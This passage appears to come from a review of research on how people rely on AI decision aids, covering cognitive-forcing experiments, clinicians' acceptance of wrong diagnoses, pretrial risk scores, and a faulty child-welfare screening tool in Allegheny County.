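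This argument draws on the dual-process theory of thinking, popularized by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. System 1 is fast and automatic and relies on rules of thumb, while System 2 is slow and deliberate. People avoid System 2 when they can because it takes effort. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of more than 100 studies in which Louise David and colleagues found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. Rules of thumb are often good enough and make up much of an expert's skill, but they also produce predictable errors.

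Doctors have tried to reduce errors in reasoning by teaching clinicians about common ones and by cognitive forcing, which interrupts clinicians while they are deciding, for example with a checklist, a pause before the diagnosis or a request to rule out an alternative. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which forcing improved diagnosis more than teaching did, and they adapted the idea to decision aids. The interruption probably has to be hard to skip, since Skitka's students saw the word "Verify" next to every prompt and followed about as many wrong prompts as before.

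### Swapping ingredients in a meal

Buçinca and colleagues showed crowd workers photographs of meals. For each meal, workers chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and then a replacement with few carbohydrates and a similar flavour. Each choice came from a list of about ten, so random guessing would identify the right ingredient about 10% of the time and get both choices right about 1% of the time.

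A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised in a photograph of a meal and suggested four replacements for the one it identified as highest in carbohydrates, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. It identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. For the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing the next highest, which had few carbohydrates. A participant could catch the error by noticing that a starchy food in the photograph was missing from the list.

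The researchers compared six versions of the screen. One offered no help. Two showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also gave the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. The remaining three were forcing designs:

- Participants saw the advice only if they clicked a button to ask for it.
- Participants answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- Participants waited 30 seconds, while a message said that the AI was processing the image, before the advice appeared.

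Each participant used two versions, with 12 scored meals in each, and the advice was wrong on three of the 12. The researchers recruited 260 people and kept the results of 199. They dropped 49 who had chosen ingredients that weren't on the plate in more than 55% of the questions, and 12 who had seen only versions that the article does not cover.

The table combines the two versions with immediate advice into one group and the three forcing designs into another, as Buçinca and colleagues did in their main analysis. The row for meals with right advice is calculated from the other figures, so it is approximate.

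| | No help | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found it when the advice was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Accepted the wrong ingredient when the advice was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

On the meals where the AI was wrong, people without help found the right ingredient about half the time, and people who saw the advice immediately almost never did. The forcing designs closed a little under half of that gap and cut overreliance from 64% to 48%, but people using them still did much worse on these meals than people without help.

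Over all the meals, the forcing designs and immediate advice did not differ significantly. The calculated row shows why. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the advice was wrong but lowered it by about five points when the advice was right, and right advice was three times as common:

change in accuracy = (share of wrong advice × 19) − (share of right advice × 5)

When 25% of the advice is wrong, the forcing step raises the total score by one point. If people behaved the same way with a better system that gave wrong advice 10% of the time, the step would lower the score by 2.6 points. The gains and losses balance when about 21% of the advice is wrong. This threshold is rough, because the published percentages are rounded and the overall difference could be due to chance. But it suggests that a forcing step can easily lower the total score when a system is very accurate.

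Both groups also scored well below the AI's 75%. This gap can only come from rejecting right suggestions, because accepting wrong ones cannot put people below the system, though Buçinca and colleagues attribute part of it to overreliance. People missed the right ingredient on about 28% of the meals where the AI had named it when they saw the advice immediately, and on about 33% with forcing. Some may have been careless, since everyone received $2.50 and only the best performer in each of three batches won a $3 bonus.

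The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, although the researchers had expected the request button to be a lighter form of forcing than the other two. Adding a confidence message to immediate advice also made no detectable difference. Only about 44 people used each version with advice, which is too few to rank the designs.

### Trust, preference and the enjoyment of thinking

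Buçinca and colleagues expected people to dislike designs that forced them to think. They report that the designs that reduced overreliance the most received the least favourable ratings. The evidence for this trade-off is weaker than it sounds. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.91 with immediate advice and 3.72 with forcing, and willingness to use the system often was 3.78 and 3.62, but neither difference was significant. People did rate the forcing designs as significantly more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64), but not as more difficult. They liked working without any help least.

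The evidence for the trade-off is mainly correlational. When the advice was wrong, people who trusted and liked the system less found the right ingredient more often. Demanding designs may reduce both liking and errors. But people who notice that the AI has overlooked a plate's main starch also have good reason to trust it less, whatever the design, and the experiment could not separate these explanations.

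The researchers used four questions to measure participants' need for cognition, a stable trait reflecting how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split them at the median. Those with a high need for cognition trusted the forcing designs significantly less than immediate advice (3.56 compared with 3.89) and were less willing to use them often (3.44 compared with 3.75). Those with a low need for cognition rated the two kinds of design about equally.

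| When the advice was wrong | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High need for cognition: found the right ingredient | 8% | 29% |
| High need for cognition: both choices right | 2% | 11% |
| High need for cognition: accepted the wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% |
| Low need for cognition: found the right ingredient | 9% | 26% |
| Low need for cognition: both choices right | 3% | 6% |
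| Low need for cognition: accepted the wrong ingredient | 50% | 37% |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly benefited people who already enjoyed thinking, and they warn that such designs could widen the gap between these people and those who enjoyed it less. Only the first group became significantly better at getting both choices right, but both groups improved significantly, and by similar amounts, at finding the ingredient. The researchers tested each group separately, and a significant gain in only one group does not show that the two effects differ.

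With immediate advice, people who enjoyed thinking accepted more wrong suggestions than others (77% compared with 50%). The others more often picked an ingredient that was neither correct nor suggested by the AI. Cau and Spano (2025) found a related pattern with explanations of single predictions. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, these explanations increased overreliance among people with a high need for cognition and reduced it among people with a low one. Enjoying thinking does not seem to protect people from plausible wrong answers, perhaps because those who enjoy it put their effort into making sense of the reasons they are given.

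### Answering before seeing a risk score

Answering first had the most supporting evidence of the three forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues took it partly from Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), a larger experiment in which 1,156 crowd workers did the pretrial task and 732 estimated the risk that borrowers would default. Each person judged 40 profiles.

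Some participants saw only the profile, and others saw the model's risk score beside it. A third group gave an estimate, then saw the score and gave another. Green and Chen also tried filling in the answer form with the model's score in advance, listing the features that had raised or lowered the score, and telling people the true outcome after each case. They paid people according to this formula, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

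prediction score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

A person who predicts a 30% risk for a defendant scores 0.91 if the defendant causes no trouble and 0.51 if the defendant is rearrested.

| | Defendants | Borrowers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profile only | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Profile and risk score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Answering first: estimate before the score | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Answering first: final estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
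| Profile, risk score and true outcomes afterwards | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People who answered before seeing the score did best in both tasks. They closed 60% of the gap between unaided people and the model for defendants and 82% for borrowers, compared with 46% and 68% for people who saw the score from the start. The advantage was significant but small, and Green and Chen estimate that it was about the same as the gain from making the model 1% more accurate. Results with the filled-in form and the list of features did not differ significantly from results with the plain score.

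Most of the improvement came before people saw the score for the case in front of them. Their first estimates were clearly better than those of people who never saw a score, although both groups had the same information about that case. Green and Chen think the scores on earlier cases had trained the first group. These people may have learned little more than the usual range, which a few scores would have been enough to teach. About 32% of the defendants in the experiment were rearrested or missed a court date, and 26% of the borrowers defaulted. Someone who answered 30% for every profile would have scored about 0.781 on defendants and 0.806 on borrowers, slightly better than people who saw the score from the start.

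This training effect complicates measures that depend on a first answer, such as relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Researchers often treat the first answer as what the person would have done without the system, but after several cases with advice, that answer may be better than it would have been had the person never used the system.

Telling people the true outcomes made their predictions worse. In the defendant task, 42.9% of first predictions matched the model's score, but after people learned the first outcome, an average of 26.4% did. Many began to answer 0% or 100%, apparently because every outcome they saw was a yes or no. A single outcome can't show whether a risk estimate is correct, since 30% can be right even if the defendant is rearrested.

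Answering first did not help people judge when to rely on the model. Green and Chen asked participants how accurate they thought the model was, and the answers did not track the accuracy of the scores they had seen in any version of the experiment. In the group that answered first, people who had seen more accurate scores rated the model as less accurate. This group also did not give more weight to the scores that turned out closer to the truth, though that is hard to do because nothing in a profile shows which of two defendants with the same risk will be rearrested. Even so, the result resembles Guo and colleagues' main reanalysis of the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, where answering first did not improve people's choice of which cases to rely on the model for.

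Asking people to answer first did reduce the uneven use of scores that Green and Chen had found in their study of disparate interactions. With the plain score, people's final estimates exceeded the model's by an average of 2.3 percentage points more for Black defendants than for white defendants. This difference fell to 0.6 points among those who answered first. Green and Chen also measured how much a high score raised people's estimates. With the plain score, this effect was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants, a difference of 0.38. The difference was 0.07 when people answered first.

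The second comparison is less reliable than it looks because Green and Chen measured the score's pull from different baselines. For people shown the plain score, the baseline was the average estimate of people who had seen no score. For people who answered first, it was their own first estimate, so any bias already in that estimate would not be counted. The comparison of final estimates does not have this problem, and it supports the same conclusion.

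These participants had little knowledge to draw on for a first answer, unlike the radiologists with whom researchers have also tested the order of advice.

### Making people wait

Buçinca and colleagues based their 30-second delay on earlier work by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who had found that a slow algorithm can improve people's judgments. In *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, Park (2020) varied only how quickly the algorithm responded, using simple visual recognition tasks in online and in-person experiments. When the algorithm was slower, people followed a good one more often and a bad one somewhat less often. This is rare in these studies, because most changes to the screen raise or lower reliance on good and bad advice together. In interviews, participants said they had used the wait to think about the task and to compare their own way of estimating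 with the algorithm's.

But a delay also affects how people regard the algorithm. According to *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (2020), people think prediction is difficult for humans, so they take visible effort as a sign that a human prediction is good. They think prediction is easy for algorithms, so they don't take effort as a sign that an algorithm's prediction is good. Maastricht University's *A system's response time and its psychological consequences* suggests that managers adjust response times so that staff trust an algorithm's predictions more. That would be risky if the algorithm were sometimes wrong, since staff would presumably trust its wrong predictions more too.

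People might reject more wrong advice after a delay because they worked out an answer while they waited, or because they decided that a slow system is a poor one. If they distrusted the slow system, they would also reject more right advice. Park's results and interviews support the first explanation, but the fall in accuracy on meals with right advice fits the second better. Buçinca and colleagues did not measure what their participants did during the 30-second wait.

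The wait was long for the task. Participants took 15 minutes on average for 26 questions and the questionnaires, or less than 35 seconds a question. Someone who used the waiting version spent six and a half minutes of a 13-question block looking at the processing message. Crowd workers on a flat fee get no extra pay for that time, but an employer would have to pay staff for it.

### Habit or calculation

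The forcing designs also fit the rival account by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people accept wrong advice because checking it takes more effort than it is worth, rather than out of habit. People who have already worked out an answer can keep it with no extra effort, and those who must wait 30 seconds lose nothing by thinking in the meantime. A higher payment reduced overreliance in the mazes, but it should make little difference if people only followed habit. The meal task offered almost no reward for checking, so its participants could have been following habit or reasonably deciding that checking wasn't worth the effort.

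The two accounts lead to different advice for designers. If the problem is habit, interrupting people should help even when checking is laborious. If it is the effort of checking, a forcing step will have little lasting effect unless the explanation also makes errors easier to find, and people will look for ways around it. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Milan, told Communications of the ACM that professionals in medicine or law may accept the extra mental effort, but that users of consumer products typically abandon systems that demand it, even when it would improve their decisions.

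Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, based on the AI's uncertainty and the person's need for cognition. By the rough calculation from the meal task, these would be cases where the advice is wrong more than about one time in five, or where a well-calibrated confidence score is below about 80%. Bansal and colleagues applied a similar idea in their adaptive explanations, which did not raise accuracy significantly. A forcing step might do better because people can't skim past it, but Buçinca and colleagues left that for later work. Other researchers have since tried forcing steps with language models, for example in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), where an AI helped people with writing.

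## Experiments with doctors and other professionals

Crowd workers know little about fake reviews or defendants, so they have little basis for questioning a system's advice. Doctors have years of training, but earlier research gives reasons to doubt that they will notice when a system is wrong. Professional pilots shut down a healthy engine because of a false warning, and professional forecasters gave good advice from an algorithm less weight than laypeople did. Experts might therefore accept wrong advice in their own field and also reject correct advice.

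Researchers studied reliance on decision aids mainly in doctors. Some deliberately mixed wrong advice with correct advice. Others used advice from a working model, including its mistakes.

### Planted errors in general practice

Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015), in *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support*, asked seven clinicians with general medical training but no special knowledge of balance disorders to diagnose fictional patients with vertigo and other balance problems. Six clinicians worked through eight patients each, and the seventh managed only four. They entered the patient's history, symptoms and test results into a prototype, which displayed a diagnosis, a percentage of certainty and a list of supporting facts. The researchers had written this output themselves, without a model, and made four of the eight diagnoses wrong, though each wrong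 diagnosis shared some symptoms or test results with the right one. Four clinicians saw a full list of supporting facts, and three saw a list with only the test results.

| | Full list of facts | Test results only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted wrong diagnoses | 11 of 15 | 7 of 12 |
| Accepted right diagnoses | 12 of 13 | 9 of 12 |

The clinicians accepted two thirds of the wrong diagnoses. Those who saw the full list accepted more diagnoses, both right and wrong, much as crowd workers later did when they saw reasons for a model's answer. But one or two people could have produced the whole difference. Three of the seven clinicians accepted every diagnosis, and two of those three had the full list. Bussone and colleagues ran no statistical tests because the sample was so small.

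The percentage of certainty given with a diagnosis made little difference to whether clinicians accepted it. They accepted 21 of 26 diagnoses with a high percentage and 18 of 26 with a low one. Ignoring the percentage didn't make them less accurate in this experiment, because the researchers had made half the diagnoses wrong at each level. Four clinicians didn't understand what the percentage meant.

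One clinician accepted the aid's diagnosis, saying, "I guess this thing knows more than me." Several wanted to see the evidence against the diagnosis and the alternatives a doctor would need to rule out. Participants wanted this list of alternatives, called a differential diagnosis, in about a quarter of the cases. A list of facts that match the diagnosis can't replace it, because many disorders share the same symptoms.

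### Specialists and other physicians

Bussone's clinicians were working outside their specialty. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared specialists with other doctors on the same cases. The researchers recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight patients from a chest X-ray and a short clinical history, with advice on the screen from the start. The advice was wrong in two cases, chosen at random for each participant. Experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told half the participants that it came from a system called CHEST-AI and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson.

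The table shows how participants handled the two wrong diagnoses. The last two rows are calculated from the published figures, assuming the reported gaps in accuracy between right and wrong advice are in percentage points.

| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Rejected one | 44.2% | 40.9% |
| Rejected neither | 27.5% | 41.7% |
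| Average acceptance of wrong advice | 50% | 62% |
| Average acceptance of right advice | 90% | 75% |

Radiologists were much better than the other physicians at telling right advice from wrong, but they still accepted half of the wrong advice. They accepted right advice about 41 percentage points more often than wrong advice, whereas the gap for the other physicians was about 13 points. Over all eight cases, radiologists agreed with the advice more often than the other physicians, in about 80% of cases compared with 72%, because they recognised more of the right diagnoses. Gaube and colleagues write that physicians with less expertise were particularly inclined to agree with the advice, but this is true only of wrong advice.

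Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they believed it came from an AI, but this belief did not affect the accuracy of their diagnoses. The other physicians rated the advice about the same in both cases. A hospital that surveyed its radiologists would have learned that they distrusted the system and might have wrongly concluded that they would resist its errors.

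Two features of the design make the acceptance rates hard to interpret. No group read the X-rays without advice, so some participants who accepted a wrong diagnosis may have reached it on their own. This is plausible because the researchers included cases with abnormalities where readers often overlook them, such as behind the heart. The researchers also counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct, whatever the participant proposed instead, so the participants' true accuracy on those cases was probably lower than the table implies.

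Gaube and colleagues found that neither years of practice nor attitude towards AI significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice, although more experienced radiologists were more accurate overall. More than two thirds of the participants were under 35, so the experiment provides little evidence about doctors late in their careers.

Less experienced doctors may still gain the most from a good system, since they have more errors to correct. In an experiment on skin lesions by Tschandl and colleagues (2020), people and computer together did better than either alone, and less experienced readers improved most, according to *Man, Machine, or Both?*, an article on dermoscopy (the examination of skin lesions under magnification). This is one of the few results in medicine that show complementary performance. Gaube and colleagues cite the same experiment in support of the concern that less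 experienced doctors may also be more susceptible to wrong advice. Both can be true, and which matters more depends on how often the system is wrong.

### Radiologists reading mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested radiologists with little, moderate and long experience. The radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, with a category suggested by an AI system. Some of the suggestions were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience rated significantly less accurately when the suggestion was wrong, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

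Long experience therefore did not make radiologists immune to wrong suggestions. But as Diagnostic Imaging notes, the study did not compare them with radiologists reading without AI, so we can't tell how many of the errors the suggestions caused. The chest X-ray study had the same problem.

Dratsch told RSNA (2023), the radiological society that publishes the journal, that the team planned to use eye-tracking to study how radiologists decide with AI. Another mammography experiment, reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, has used eye-tracking. The median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was none. Readers also looked at these cases less often and for less time. This suggests one reason why expertise may not help, since a specialist who would recognise a tumour after studying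 it can still miss it if a reassuring suggestion leads them to look away sooner.

### Clinicians who ignored right advice

Doctors also reject correct advice, and in some experiments this hurt their performance more than accepting wrong advice did. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) recruited 220 American clinicians online, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Each clinician saw 17 scenarios, of which five had no recommendation, eight had a correct one and four had a wrong one. The researchers simulated the recommendations and told participants that each came from a different model, to keep them from forming an opinion of any one model's accuracy.

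Five experienced specialists in psychiatric drugs had scored 24 antidepressants for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). A clinician's score was the value of the drug they chose.

| | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
| Right recommendation | 0.384 |
| Wrong recommendation | 0.299 |
| All scenarios with a recommendation | 0.356 |
| Always choosing the recommended drug | 0.667 |

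On average, the recommendations made no difference to clinicians' scores. Wrong ones significantly lowered the score, by 0.058 compared with no recommendation, and correct ones raised it by a nonsignificant 0.027. Underreliance lowered scores far more than overreliance did, although Jacobs and colleagues stress the danger of overreliance. When the recommendation was correct, accepting it would have earned a score of 1, but clinicians averaged 0.384.

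Whether this was a mistake depends on the reliability of the ground truth, which was the consensus of five specialists, all from the north-eastern United States. Without help, the clinicians scored below what the specialists considered a fair choice. They may have known less than the specialists or had defensible reasons to disagree, since doctors often have to try several antidepressants before one works. The scores measure agreement with a small group of experts, and there were no patient outcomes to show who was right.

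Jacobs and colleagues also varied the explanations. When the recommendation was wrong, clinicians who saw which facts in the patient's history had contributed to it had the lowest average score (0.262), significantly worse than with no recommendation. Clinicians who saw the same wrong recommendations without an explanation scored 0.298, but the two margins of error overlap widely, so the experiment is clearer evidence of harm from wrong recommendations than of harm from explanations. In another experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, explanations did not significantly increase how often people followed the advice. Several participants commented that the factors listed in the explanation made no physiological sense to them.

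A side result casts some doubt on the antidepressant data. Clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time. Those who called themselves "extremely familiar" chose it 5% of the time, close to the rate of about 4% expected from picking at random among 24 drugs. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that experience with machine learning may make clinicians less willing to use its recommendations. But clinicians who reported more familiarity also rated the recommendations as more useful and had lower scores. Some of them may have answered carelessly, since the researchers recruited through social media and paid each person with a $20 gift card.

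### Answering before or after the advice

Green and Chen's crowd workers made slightly better predictions when they answered before seeing a risk score. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested the same change with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist examined X-rays of 40 dogs and judged which of 33 possible findings were present in each dog. The AI was a model that Mars was considering for use, and the researchers did not plant its errors. It gave a probability for every finding and put a red triangle next to those it rated at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output with the X-ray. The other eight gave provisional answers before seeing it and could then revise them.

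Radiologists who answered before seeing the aid's output revised only 70 of 10,560 judgments, and they switched in about 5% of the cases where they disagreed with the aid. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, people who saw only a label switched in nearly 30% of disagreements. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but the radiologists clearly tended to keep their first answers. Fogliato and colleagues attribute this to the effort of reopening a finished analysis, since a radiologist who has just judged 33 findings has to stop and reassess them.

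| | Advice from the start | Answering first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marked findings that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Called the AI useful (share of images) | 36% | 17% |

On the clearer findings, where the lead radiologist's classification implied that colleagues would mostly agree, radiologists who saw the advice from the start did slightly better when it was right and slightly worse when it was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups, but it is a poor measure here because only 7% of the findings were present. Someone who marked every finding absent would have scored 93%, higher than either group, while missing all the dogs' problems.

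The red triangles allowed a sharper test, because a finding rated at 61% has a triangle and one rated at 59% does not, although the model's confidence is almost the same. Among radiologists who saw the advice from the start, the share who marked a finding rose from 20% just below the threshold to 48% just above it. Among those who answered first, it rose from 25% to 40%. The second group had made nearly all its judgments before any triangle appeared, so the findings above the threshold must have differed in other ways too, perhaps because more of them were truly present. A fair estimate of the triangle's effect is therefore the difference between the two increases, about 13 points.

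The triangles influenced radiologists mostly on findings that did not need immediate treatment. On critical findings, the two groups marked the findings the AI had flagged about equally often (67% and 65%). Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into diagnosing critical findings. If so, experts protect themselves from wrong advice where they think it matters. However, this analysis was not part of the original plan.

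Radiologists who saw the advice from the start also treated disagreement with the AI as a reason to consult a colleague. When they had found a critical problem that the AI had not flagged, they said they would do so in 22% of cases, compared with 9% for those who answered before seeing the advice. The standard errors are six or seven points, and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. Still, consulting a colleague is a sensible response to conflicting advice, and an experiment that records only whether people accept or reject the advice would miss it.

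### Combining two readings of one X-ray

Radiologists in Fogliato's study mostly kept their own judgments, while those in Gaube's accepted a lot of wrong advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied how radiologists weigh an AI's probability estimates against their own. They recruited 227 professional radiologists through companies that provide remote readings and had them estimate the probability of various diseases from chest X-rays. Depending on the case, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was a real algorithm trained on about 250,000 X-rays, and the researchers planted no errors in its output. They scored the answers against the combined judgment of five senior radiologists.

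The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, but seeing its probabilities did not improve their diagnoses on average, even though they moved their estimates towards the AI's. Their diagnoses improved when the AI was very confident and got worse when it was uncertain. Seeing the probabilities also improved participants' diagnoses when they were unsure and made them worse when they were confident. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved their diagnoses.

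A perfectly rational reader could not lose by receiving more information, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the errors that would explain the loss. They describe two. The first is giving the AI's evidence too little weight, which they call automation neglect. The second is treating the AI's reading as independent of one's own although both come from the same X-ray. In simplified form, using the odds that a disease is present:

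correct odds = own odds × strength of the AI's evidence, given what the reader has already seen

actual odds = own odds × (strength of the AI's evidence taken alone)^w, where w is less than 1

Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the odds of disease at 1 to 1, or 50%. The AI's evidence taken alone would multiply the odds by 9, but it comes mostly from the same shadow, so the radiologist should multiply them by only 1.5, which gives 60%. A radiologist who forgets this overlap and gives the AI's evidence a weight of w = 0.5 multiplies the odds by 9^0.5 = 3 and arrives at 75%, which is too high. If the AI's evidence had instead come from something the radiologist missed, the full factor of 9 would apply and the right answer would be 90%, so the same radiologist's estimate of 75% would be too low.

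Agarwal and colleagues prove that a radiologist who only underweights the AI still benefits from it, just less than they could. Advice can make diagnoses worse only if the radiologist also neglects the overlap between the AI's information and their own. Since advice did make some diagnoses worse, underweighting alone can't explain the results, and telling radiologists to trust the AI more would not solve the problem. They would need some sense of which information the AI had already used.

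The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to correct these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. Few should go to a radiologist with AI, the arrangement most clinical products assume. This is a strong conclusion to draw from an experiment in which readers had little time to learn how the system behaves. It also depends on a ground truth made of other radiologists' opinions, since many chest diseases have no definitive test.

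### Small samples, selected images and planted errors

The small experiments are better at showing how experts reason than how often they err. Fogliato and colleagues collected more than 25,000 judgments, but from only 19 people, whose habits differed greatly. Their average time per X-ray ranged from a little over a minute to more than six. Thousands of judgments from one unusual person can't show how other radiologists would behave. Before analysing the data, the researchers estimated that they had only about a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in agreement with the AI.

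Planted errors show that professionals can follow wrong advice in their own field. They don't show how often a real system would mislead them. The advice was wrong half the time in Bussone's experiment, a third of the time in Jacobs's and a quarter of the time in Gaube's. The damage depends on both the system's error rate and the doctor's response:

share of cases with accepted wrong advice = share of advice that is wrong × share of wrong advice accepted

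A radiologist who accepts half of all wrong advice would accept wrong advice in 12.5% of cases if a quarter of the advice is wrong, and in 2.5% if 5% is wrong. But the radiologist might accept a larger share of a better system's errors, because people who rarely see a system fail have less reason to check it. Researchers also picked wrong diagnoses that would seem plausible, whereas a real model makes some errors that any doctor would spot and others that nobody anticipated.

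Experiments that use image sets withhold much of what a doctor would normally know about a patient. The radiologists in Fogliato's study saw one image per dog and no clinical notes, although they normally have several views and the animal's history. Agarwal and colleagues found that history improved diagnoses, so experiments without it probably understate what doctors can add to a system's advice. *Man, Machine, or Both?* raises a similar objection to studies of skin cancer, which use preselected, cropped images of lesions with confirmed diagnoses. The public image collections also contain too few pictures of darker skin, on which diagnoses are less accurate.

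No patient's treatment depended on the answers in these experiments. Gaube's participants spent 10 to 15 minutes on eight patients in return for a raffle entry, and Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that some radiologists might pay more attention at work. Doctors might check advice more carefully when the stakes are real, or less carefully when they are busy, and only studies in working clinics can measure these effects.

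## Studies of decision aids in use in clinics, courts and public agencies

In a field study, researchers follow people who use a decision aid in their ordinary work. The cases are real, and a mistake can put someone in jail or leave a child in danger. People use the aid for months or years, often have information about a case that the aid does not use, and can usually ignore its advice.

Field studies give weaker evidence about cause and effect than laboratory experiments. An agency usually gives the aid to all its staff on the same day, so researchers compare decisions before and after that day, and anything else that changed around then can distort the comparison. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a rare exception, a trial in which a judge saw a pretrial risk score only in cases picked at random. The score had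 little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

Field researchers also see the outcomes of only some decisions. Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 defendants and a judge releases 60 of them. If police rearrest nine of the 60, the tool was wrong about those nine. But nobody can know what the other 40 would have done if released, or whether the judge was right to override the tool. Researchers in courts therefore can't count overreliance and underreliance as laboratory researchers do.

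### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed how professionals responded to wrong advice in real cases. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls about suspected abuse or neglect to send for investigation. From August 2016 they also saw a score from 1 to 20, which the Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculated from public records such as earlier welfare contacts and criminal history. For each child, the tool estimated the risk that the county would place the child outside the home and the risk that someone would call about the child again. The worker saw the highest score for any child on either risk. If a placement score was 18 or more, the screen marked the call as a mandatory investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

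The fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so some calls got a score that was too high or too low, though most scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared workers' decisions with both versions. They excluded calls that had no score or that workers had no discretion over, leaving 11,802 calls.

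After they got the tool, workers changed which calls they sent for investigation. Among calls with a recalculated placement score of 18 or more, the share they sent rose from 58% to 71%, while they sent fewer low-risk and moderate-risk calls. The overall share stayed at about 45%, probably because the county investigates as many calls as its resources allow.

The workers did not always follow the tool, however. They investigated 66% of the calls that the screen marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked only because of the fault. They compensated better for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. When the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low on a call that should have had the mandatory label, they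 were still as likely to investigate as when the label appeared. For scores that were too high, De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear difference in investigation rates only in the highest band.

Later decisions by social workers support the hotline workers' judgment. Among investigated calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose score was too low and to 15% of the others. This evidence is incomplete because nobody visited the families whose calls the hotline workers had closed.

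De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that workers were able to override the tool in many of the cases where it was wrong. But a worker who judged each call from the records and never looked at the score would also have investigated fewer of the wrongly marked calls, because those families had less alarming histories. The workers' decisions did move towards the tool's scores after 2016, so they can't have ignored it altogether. Yet for the highest-risk calls the displayed score seems to have made no difference, which is hard to reconcile with the rise from 58% to 71%. Workers may have learned from the scores which kinds of family the county wanted investigated, and applied that lesson even when a particular score was wrong.

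De-Arteaga and colleagues judged whether a displayed score was wrong by comparing it with the score the tool would have shown without the fault. A correctly calculated score can still be a poor guide to whether a child is in danger.

The researchers think that three features of the hotline probably helped. Workers could still open the county's data system, which held the correct records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and it is unclear whether people hired later would do as well. Bainbridge had raised the same worry about plant operators who lose practice when their work is automated. Finally, the tool showed only a score, without reasons. A list of reasons might have revealed the zeros, or it might have persuaded workers that they didn't need to check the records. The county didn't vary any of these features, so the researchers could not test their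 effects.

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed and observed workers who used the same tool. Workers overrode the score when they knew something about the family that wasn't in the records, or when they thought they could judge a particular matter better than the tool. They also knew that the tool estimated what might happen to a child over a long period, while a worker on the phone wanted to know whether the child was safe now. Under pressure from the organisation, some workers still went along with scores they doubted. In a record of decisions, these cases would look like reliance, although the workers did not trust the advice.

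### Bail in Kentucky

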